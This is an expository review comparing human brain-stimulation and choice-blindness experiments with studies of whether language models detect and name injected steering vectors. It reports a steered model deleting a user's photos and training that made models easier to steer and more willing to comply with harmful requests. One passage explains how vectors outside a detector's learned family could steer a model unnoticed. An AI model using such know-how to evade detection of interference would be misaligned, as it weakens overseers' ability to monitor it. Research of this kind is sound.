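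A vector's name can also be misleading. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered models with a "pain" direction that other researchers had extracted. When completing prompts that ended in "I feel:", the steered Llama-3.1-8B wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never a word for physical pain. The direction still had a distinctive effect on behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under "pain" and at most 29% under "sadness". When Ferrara asked the models what had changed, they almost never mentioned pain.

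### Does this count as emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They say this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the functional claim goes too far. In their view, emotion involves interpreting a situation flexibly, so that the same event can frighten one person and excite another. It also reorganises how the person processes information, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions.

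On the first point, they object that Claude has one consistent vector per emotion, whereas brain-imaging studies find that the same emotion looks different from one person and occasion to the next. But each vector is an average over 1,200 stories. Averaging would produce a single direction even if the individual cases varied widely, so the vector's existence is weak evidence that the cases are uniform.

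Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is that the vectors change what Claude writes without changing how it processes information. They correctly note that the structure of the computation is the same for every token, but a model can write more or fewer tokens of reasoning before it acts. In the system card, steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors reduced that reasoning, which looks like the faster decision they ask for. They would also want to see attention narrow and the change last for a whole episode, which that experiment did not test.

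Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found an effect that lasts after steering stops. They first had models write short passages, without steering, about two meaningless places with names like "Zone K7". The models then reprocessed the same text while the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant vector during the passages about one zone. Finally, with steering off, each model chose which zone to continue in. Five of the seven models favoured a zone more when its vector had been pleasant, and the effect grew with steering strength, although the visible text was the same. The difference lay in the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

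Animals similarly come to prefer a place where something good has happened to them. But the effect on the models' choices was about as large when the passages described a visit by a woman called Maya. The lasting effect seems to have been only an opinion of the zone, not a memory of the model's own mood.

Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool to cancel the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4 to 5% for pleasant ones. In one of those turns it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Escaping an unpleasant state is one of the main signs researchers use to recognise such states in animals, so this is some of the best evidence for something that works like an emotion. Berg and Kaiser don't take it as evidence of experience. The model's denial is also weak evidence, since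 training can produce such statements.

Doctors don't know in advance what an electrode will make a patient feel. They name the emotion afterwards, calling it despair, for example, because the patient weeps and says that she no longer wants to live. Researchers name a model's emotion before the experiment, after the stories they used to build the vector. They can then steer the model to see how the vector affects its behaviour, and for several emotions the effect is roughly what the name would lead us to expect. But steering can't give them an independent report of the emotion like the one doctors get from the patient.

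## Experiments on whether people recognise an outside influence on their choices

Patients can describe what they feel without knowing what caused it, as Delgado's turning patient and A.K. did. To find out how often and why people miss an outside influence, researchers need to choose the influence themselves and compare what people do with and without it.

### A magnetic pulse and a free choice

*Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (Brasil-Neto et al., 1992) tested whether TMS could bias a choice without the person noticing. Volunteers waited for the click of the magnetic coil, then decided whether to extend their left or right index finger. The pulse went to the motor cortex on one side, to an area further forward or, as a control, into the air. After a pulse to the motor cortex, volunteers more often moved the hand on the opposite side, but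 they were unaware of the bias. The team concluded that an outside influence can affect how the brain prepares a movement without disturbing the person's sense of willing it.

The bias appeared mainly when volunteers responded within 200 milliseconds and was absent from slower responses. *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection* (Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett, 2003) points out that such fast responses followed only 7% of the pulses to the motor cortex and less than 2% of the others, too few for reliable statistics. The experimenters also moved the coil into place before each pulse, so volunteers knew which side would be stimulated, and that could have influenced their choice.

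Hallett had worked on the original experiment as well. In the new one, the team fixed a coil over each side of the head and fired the coils in random order, with some pulses directed into the air as controls. Volunteers chose the hand opposite the pulse on 45% of 470 real trials and 47% of 464 control trials. When they responded quickly to real pulses, they also chose that hand 45% of the time. Stronger pulses made no difference, and neither did a large round coil like the one Ammon and Gandevia had used in 1990, when they reported a similar bias. With only 11 volunteers, Sohn and colleagues could have missed a small effect, but they were unlikely to have missed the "clear and predictable" one described in the first report.

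*Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a 2021 review, still cites the 1992 result among the evidence that stimulation can induce conscious will, but the result is too unreliable to support that claim.

Stimulating the parietal cortex has biased hand choice more successfully than stimulating the motor cortex. *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (2019) found no change in hand choice when ten people received a weak, steady current through the scalp over the motor cortex. But Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex*, shifted the choices of 16 people by stimulating further back. They also cite an experiment in which a TMS pulse to the left parietal cortex made people less likely to use their right hand. Stimulation can therefore probably bias a simple choice.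 These experiments measured choices and reaction times, so they don't show whether a biased choice feels free.

### Wanting to move, moving, and knowing it

Electrode studies provide better evidence on what an induced intention feels like. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated seven patients during awake brain surgery, three in the parietal cortex and four in the premotor cortex, just in front of the motor cortex. Parietal stimulation gave patients a strong desire to move a limb or to speak, although they did neither. When the team increased the current, patients believed they had moved or spoken, and one asked what he had just said, but recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Premotor stimulation made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

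Before his team made A.K. laugh, Itzhak Fried had already produced urges to move by stimulating a third area, the supplementary motor cortex. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) stimulated 299 sites on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres in 13 patients. They got a response at 129 sites, and at 15 of these, in four patients, it was an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen.

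The urge a patient felt did not always match the movement that a higher current produced at the same site. At one site, 4 milliamperes gave a patient an urge to move her right leg inward, and 5 milliamperes rotated her right shoulder. At some other sites, increasing the current never produced a movement. These results suggest that patients weren't just noticing movements too weak to see.

Such urges seem to be uncommon. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations of roughly the same region in 38 patients and found an urge without movement in only two. Fried and colleagues suspect that doctors often miss urges, because urges occur just below the current that causes a movement and patients may not think them worth mentioning. But staff at Trevisi's hospital also raised the current in small steps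 and asked patients each time what they noticed. About half of the 15 sites in the earlier study came from one patient, so some people may be more prone to such urges than others.

The urges also felt different from the parietal intentions. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* reports that Fried's patients felt compelled to move, while Desmurget's felt they wanted to. Evidently, an intention caused by electrical current can feel more or less like one's own, even when no movement follows.

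*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patients noticed when stimulation interrupted a movement they had chosen to make. Twelve people having surgery for brain tumours kept manipulating a handle with the right hand. Eight of them said "OK" while it was going well and "STOP" if they had difficulty, and the other four answered a question immediately after the current ended. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or the area that processes touch could stop the hand. Patients noticed this in all ten trials on the touch area. In the premotor trials, they said "OK" with a motionless hand eight times out of nine, and the patients questioned afterwards were wrong all four times. The experiment was small and had no sham trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

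| Stimulation | Did the patient want to move? | Did the body move? | What the patient believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex (Penfield) | No | Yes | The surgeon moved my hand |
| Inner frontal surface, weak current (Fried) | Felt an urge | No | I feel an urge to move |
| Parietal, weaker current (Desmurget) | Yes | No | I want to move |
| Parietal, stronger current (Desmurget) | Yes | No | I moved |
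| Premotor, patient at rest (Desmurget) | No | Yes | I did not move |
| Premotor, during a task (Fornia) | Yes | It stopped | I am still moving |
| Touch area, during a task (Fornia) | Yes | It stopped | I have stopped |

Intention, movement and awareness can thus occur without one another in nearly every combination, depending on the site stimulated. Fornia and colleagues explain this with a comparator, a system that predicts the result of an intended movement and checks the prediction against what happens. If the check doesn't run, the patient keeps believing the prediction. A patient who thinks he has spoken when he hasn't might similarly have a strong prediction that nothing corrects.

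Two explanations have been proposed for why Desmurget's patients moved without knowing it. The patients had no intention to move, so their brains may have made no prediction to check, or the current may have disrupted the check itself. The experience of Penfield's patients supports the second explanation, because they had no intention to move either and still noticed their hands moving. However, they may have noticed because they had a better view of their hands.

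### Reasons for choices people did not make

Researchers can also interfere with a choice without touching the brain. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face.

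The 120 participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 swapped rounds (13%). Including those who claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. The team called this failure to notice choice blindness. Raters who did not know which rounds involved a swap found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those from the other rounds.

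Participants must have made up some of their explanations, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Other explanations fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the face on the card was solemn. Many were too general to classify. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people sometimes invent reasons, but not that participants invented all of their explanations.

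Participants may notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out reluctance to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility more thoroughly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the team later told them about the swaps and asked which rounds were involved, they identified 84% of the swapped rounds and wrongly picked only about 3% of the normal ones. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

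Eight of the ten said they had just given reasons for the picture in front of them, which means they were going along with the experiment rather than confabulating.

The results were different for another 23 participants, who saw black-and-white faces more like the 2005 photographs. They objected to 60% of swaps, but afterwards identified only 29% of those they had let pass. Their pupils widened at swapped faces even when they didn't report the swap at the time or afterwards. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed, but pupils might also react to a mismatch the person isn't aware of. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom with faces and abstract patterns, people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice, which is hard to explain as politeness. Choice blindness is probably real for forgettable pictures but less common than the 13% figure suggests.

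Researchers can apply the same check to language models. If a steered model doesn't mention the vector, they can tell it that some of its replies were steered, ask which ones, and count how often it wrongly picks an unsteered reply.

### Guessing at one's own reasons

The most famous invented explanations come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres to control epilepsy. Something shown on the left then reaches only the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere usually does the talking. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean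 out a chicken shed.

His left hemisphere had seen the claw and the shovel but not the snow. Gazzaniga argued that this hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. P.S.'s answer resembles that of Delgado's patient, but the evidence for the true cause is better here because the experimenters had chosen the pictures. His answer was a sensible guess given what the speaking hemisphere had seen, but he was wrong to state it as something he knew. However, few people have had this operation, and years of epilepsy had already altered their brains.

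*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that everyone does something similar. People have little or no direct access to the mental process behind their actions, it argues, so when asked why they acted, they judge which causes seem plausible, much as an onlooker would. In its best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue this work, because it can show that a particular person is mistaken, whereas the stocking study relied on a pattern across many people.

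*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. It also objects to the use of onlookers. If an onlooker and a participant give the same reason, the participant may be guessing, but both may also be right.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal in the stocking case. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be reporting her impression correctly. The pair's position could have caused that impression, and she could not discover this by examining her thoughts. Her explanation would be incomplete in the same way as A.K.'s.

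People identify the causes of their choices more accurately when they consciously weigh those causes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to choose between options with several attributes, as people do when renting a home, and then to report how they had decided. The reports were often accurate when compared with computational models of the choices. This is consistent with the stocking study, because someone may know that she cared more about rent than about garden size without knowing that the order of the listings also influenced her.

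### Where an influence enters, and whether it fits

Comparing these experiments suggests a hypothesis, though none of them tests all of it. People tend to treat an induced effect as their own if it makes sense in the situation and the influence acts before the brain forms an intention and checks the outcome against it. They disown the effect if the influence bypasses the intention and the brain can still check the outcome against what it intended.

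There is fairly good evidence that where an influence enters the brain affects whether people recognise it. Stimulating the motor cortex produced movements that patients attributed to the surgeon, while stimulating the parietal cortex produced intentions that felt like their own. *Identifying the Brain Networks Involved in Free Will*, from Neuroscience News, describes similar evidence from brain damage. In people with alien limb syndrome, who don't feel that they are moving the affected limb when it moves, the damage fell in a different network from damage that took away the will to move or speak. This supports the idea that wanting to move is separate from feeling that the movement is one's own, but it doesn't show which comes first.

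But Fried's patients felt compelled by their urges, so an influence can act before the movement and still not feel like one's own. The hand-choice experiment, which would have been the most direct evidence from healthy people, also failed to replicate. A better test would be to stimulate several areas in the same patient, produce the same movement each time, and ask the patient the same question about it.

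The evidence for fit is weaker. In the Tübingen experiment with faces, participants objected less often when the two faces were similarly attractive, as the hypothesis predicts, but similarity made no difference in the original study. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. An effect may therefore need to match what people meant to do as well as what they wanted.

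If the hypothesis also applies to models, it is another reason to expect that they will often fail to detect steering that fits the conversation, because the vector acts before the layers that produce both the answer and any comment on it. Forcing a word into the model's reply is more like moving a patient's hand, because the word appears regardless of what the model was about to write.

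## Experiments on whether models notice and explain injected concepts

A steered model may fail to mention the vector because nobody asked about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models directly. He used concept injection, which steers a model with a vector for a known concept to test what the model reports about its own state. Because he knew which vector he had added and when, he could check whether each report was correct.

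### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection if it meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but its answer isn't grounded if it is only repeating what it learned in training. The third criterion, internality, rules out descriptions that a model works out by reading its own output, as a model steered towards weddings might do after writing about them.

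The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. The model must register that it is in a certain state, not just put the state into words. Suppose a researcher adds a vector for love and asks what the model is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because the vector has made that word likely. The answer is true, but the model could have produced it without first recognising the thought.

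Lindsey therefore first asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Injecting a vector for love makes the model more likely to say "love", but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely, so a correct "yes" suggests an extra step of processing. He treats this as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, not as proof.

### What Claude noticed

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. For bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. At the start of each test he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, which put it in much the same position as a patient during brain mapping.

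A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and did not mention the concept before reporting the injection. At the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injected vector. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey ran these tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, so current models may have quite different rates.

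Lindsey also checked two simpler explanations. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model also did not seem to be reporting detections just so that it could talk about the concept, because the success rate was still 18% when he invited it to discuss any concept it chose if it had detected nothing.

At low strengths, the model usually denied that anything had happened, though the concept sometimes appeared in the denial. With a vector for "ocean", it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey injected concepts at later layers, the model sometimes noticed only after writing the word. One reply described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. That reply fails the internality test because the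 model could have inferred the injection from the word it had just written. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and with still stronger vectors it often wrote nonsense.

A model that correctly names an injected concept may still invent details about it. Opus 4.1 correctly identified "constellations" and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey could confirm that constellations was the injected concept, but not that anything had appeared vividly.

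The warning about injected thoughts, which steered models don't get in ordinary use, seems to have mattered a lot. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes more often with an injected vector (42%) than without one (20%), but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the concept.

The models could also keep an injected concept separate from what they were reading. Lindsey added a vector while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All nine models performed well above chance on both tasks. Similarly, the veteran who saw his old school still knew that he was in hospital.

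### A word put in the model's mouth

In his most informative experiment on the question of ownership, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally apologised and called the word an accident.

Next he repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, before the forced word. The model then more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason why it had come to mind. It gave the reason confidently in one case, but in the "bread" case it began a strange explanation and then backed away from it.

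A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just confused by being steered. Adding the "bread" vector afterwards, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say the word, did not work either, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that had been best for detecting thoughts did nothing, so the model probably uses different mechanisms to detect a thought and to check whether it meant to say a word.

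*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes the reverse experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. The model answered a vague question and correctly reported that nobody else had written the start of its answer. The researchers then replaced its stored intermediate results for the question with those from a more specific question that called for a different topic. The model reported that someone had inserted its answer, although it had written every word. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was finished, which suggests that the model checks its stored plan when someone asks, rather than while it is answering. This doesn't conflict with Lindsey's second control, because he added a concept to later words, whereas the swap changed the record of earlier ones.

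Forcing the word without injecting a vector is equivalent to a choice-blindness trial, because it changes the outcome but not the original intention. Claude usually noticed the forced word, but its task was easier than that of people in choice-blindness trials, because "bread" after an unrelated sentence is easier to notice than a swap between similar faces. Models do worse when the insertion is plausible. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model Lindsey tested, detected 9% to 35% of inserted replies that went against its preferences, with no false alarms.

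With the vector, Lindsey changed the model's apparent intention as well as the outcome, so there was no mismatch for the model to detect. The equivalent in a patient would be stimulating the parietal cortex to produce a wish to move a hand, then the motor cortex to move it. The human evidence suggested that people regard an induced effect as their own if the influence comes before the intention and the result fits. The forced-word experiment supports both conditions more directly than any of the human experiments, because the word stays the same while only the timing or content of the vector changes. But it tests only whether the vector fits the word, not whether it fits the conversation, so it is still unknown whether a model is more likely to miss a vector for sadness in a conversation about a funeral.

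### More than a tendency to say yes

Steering can make a small model more likely to answer yes to almost any question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought and, separately, asked it unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Injecting the vectors made the model more likely to say yes to both. This general shift fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect injected thoughts, so Lindsey's control on unrelated questions is essential.

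Asking the model where the vector was avoids this problem. In their earlier study, *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked the same small model which of ten sentences they had injected a vector into. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. It also picked the stronger of two injections 83% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the team injected the vectors at later layers.

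Finding the altered sentence may be less impressive than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a similar task with nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the altered one from the model's activations. The classifier was right 37% of the time when the model's weights were still random, and 98% of the time early in training, when the model's own answers were no better than guessing (11%). By the end of the main training, the model's answers were right 90% of the time.

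Attention therefore carries a trace of the disturbance forward whether or not the model has learned anything. The model has to learn to report the trace, but it doesn't have to learn to examine its own reasoning in general. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same trace as their classifier. The finished model's score also depended on the injection layer, falling from 90% at layer 0 to 38% at layer 6.

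Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct answer in Lindsey's trials doesn't show whether the model detected a change to its activations or only that something was unusual, because the two always occur together. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed Lindsey's original test, but they often classified the new trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

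This is good evidence that these models don't specifically recognise interference with their activations, but weaker evidence that they can't introspect. Penfield's patient who heard an orchestra thought someone was playing a gramophone. She too mistook an internal disturbance for something outside her, yet she could still report her own experience. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But they argue that the burden of proof is on those who claim that models do this, because a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number got too large would pass Lindsey's test without monitoring anything.

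### Knowing that something happened, but not what

Lindsey required a model to both detect the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately. They used 821 concepts and two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 14%. The figures for Llama were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the unsteered trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

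The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. When Qwen guessed wrong, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partly recognised the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

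Lederman and Mahowald then changed how well the model named the concept without much changing how well it detected the injection. When they made the model say the concept word before the test began, it became considerably better at naming the concept but only a little better at detecting the injection. When they stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the vectors were in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while right ones could take about 43. These results suggest that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, and that continued steering sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

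But their other controls show that even the detection results should be interpreted cautiously. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and in 16% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either of these at that setting, so it probably did detect some of them. However, detection rates from a single prompt include some yes answers given only because the model tends to agree.

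Stimulated patients such as A.K. usually have the opposite difficulty of knowing what they feel but not what caused it. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because the researchers told Qwen about injections and asked whether one had occurred.

A model may also carry more information than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers almost always denied the injection, but when the researchers converted activations at intermediate layers directly into words, they found signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

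Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, up from 0.61 without the document. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the answers carried about a third of the information needed. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering makes a concept more likely to appear in the answer whether or not the model has recognised it. That could explain some of the 1.05 bits, but it doesn't easily explain the low rate of false positives.

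Asking a model doesn't always reveal the information inside it. Ferrara trained a model to name an injected pain state without error, but when models without that training were asked, their rate of pain reports exceeded that of matched controls by only 2.2 percentage points at most.

### Why the default answer is no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B answers when asked whether it notices an injected concept. Features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, normally push the model towards "no". An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a disturbance in some direction, and together these suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can say "yes".

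To test this, the team reset 200 gates to their unsteered levels while leaving the vector in place, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it fill in the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct answers on this test only from 58% to 46%. Detecting and naming thus depend on largely different parts of the model, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion with a different kind of evidence.

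Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not researchers had injected a vector. Another model, OLMo, learned to tell trials with a vector from those without one when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, but not when they trained it on good replies alone. OLMo can locate an altered sentence without any of this later training, so locating a disturbance and deciding whether there was one also seem to be different abilities.

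Assistant training probably suppresses correct reports as well. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at a fairly low steering strength rose from 11% to 64%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7%. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts may still deny them when there is something to report, so its denial is weak evidence that it registered nothing. Similarly, a patient's silence doesn't prove that the current had no effect.

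In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in three smaller models. They added a vector at one of ten words, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Some attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the team gave the first group activations from an injection at one word and the later heads activations from an injection at another, the model usually gave the position of the second injection. But when they reset the first group, the model often answered "none" even though the later heads still had the position.

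Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching off whole layers of attention made little difference to detection in Gemma. The results may differ because the tasks differed, or because Zou and colleagues searched for groups of heads that work together. Zou and colleagues also reply to sceptics that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the model's report meets Lindsey's criteria, though this is partly a dispute about what "introspection" means. Neither study found a general ability to inspect thoughts, and Lindsey himself suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms that developed for other purposes.

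### Training a model to notice

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injected vectors using 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 other concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections after training, up from 7.9%, with no false positives. The worst, Llama 3 8B, detected 43%. The table lists the best result alongside those from the other studies.

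| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect vectors | 96% | 71% | 0% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different injection strengths and prompts. The figures for the two largest models also come from whichever layer gave the highest rate, and they leave out incoherent replies. But training clearly makes a large difference, and naming an injected concept is always harder than detecting it.

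Rivera and Africa explain why a model can learn this. If activations vary randomly around what is normal for a prompt, how easy a vector is to detect depends on

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where α and v are the steering strength and vector, as before, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose that v has a length of 2 and that activations along it have a standard deviation of 4. The ratio is then α × 2/4. At a strength of 2 it is 1, a disturbance no bigger than ordinary variation, and at a strength of 8 it is 4, which is hard to miss. Detection should therefore rise steeply once the strength passes some threshold. In Gemma 2 9B it went from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The formula also implies that a vector is harder to detect if it points in a direction where activations already vary a lot.

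The trained models were nevertheless easier to steer. Rivera and Africa asked five of them factual questions while adding vectors for plausible wrong answers. Averaged over six steering strengths, Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer it was being steered towards in 40% of trials, up from 14% before training, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so in 35%, up from 21%. The other three models also did so more often after training.

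Some of this increase is misleading. At high steering strengths, the original models often wrote nonsense, which didn't count as giving the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged the models. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training, and Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%.

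Still, there is no reason to expect a model to resist a vector just because it can detect it. The vector affects both the model's answer and its report about the vector, but the report doesn't feed back into the answer. Rivera and Africa trained the models to report vectors, not to undo their effects. To resist, a model would also need to work out what it would have answered without the vector, which it can't do just from knowing that something has interfered. Similarly, Delgado's patient couldn't keep his fingers straight even when he was warned. Models can also resist without being trained to detect vectors, since some occasionally recover in the middle of a steered answer.

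The way researchers build a vector affects whether a trained model detects it. Rivera and Africa compared vectors of the same length built by several methods. Their Gemma model detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but 9% or fewer of those that pointed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than interference in general. Someone who wanted to steer the model unnoticed could look for a method that produces vectors outside that family, as long as they still had the intended effect.

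A similar worry applies to models without this training. Researchers make each concept vector by subtracting the average for a set of other words, so the vector depends on which words they choose. Rivera and Africa used household objects and other common items, so their vector for "justice" would contain some of the difference between ideas and objects as well as the idea of justice. Lindsey used random words. If most were concrete, that might be one reason Claude detected abstract nouns best. Researchers could check by rebuilding the vectors with different words and seeing whether the model still detects the same concepts.

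### Reporting an ordinary preference

In normal use, people ask models to explain their choices, not to detect injected vectors. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had secret preferences, such as how much they cared about a washing machine's noise and price. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state those preferences as numbers.

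Early in training, the model chose well, but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (r = 0.25). The correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. Choosing and reporting depended on more similar parts of the network in the accurate models. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups, as did choosing in the accurate models, but choosing in the inaccurate models relied most on layer 49.

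The researchers also tested whether the location of a preference matters by training only the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained the later layers too. A preference stored in early enough layers can apparently affect both the choice and what the model says about it.

A model's accurate report of a preference doesn't show that it can identify where the preference came from, and the same was true of the people Morris and colleagues studied. Qwen could report how much a character cared about noise without being able to report that researchers had chosen the strength of that preference at random.

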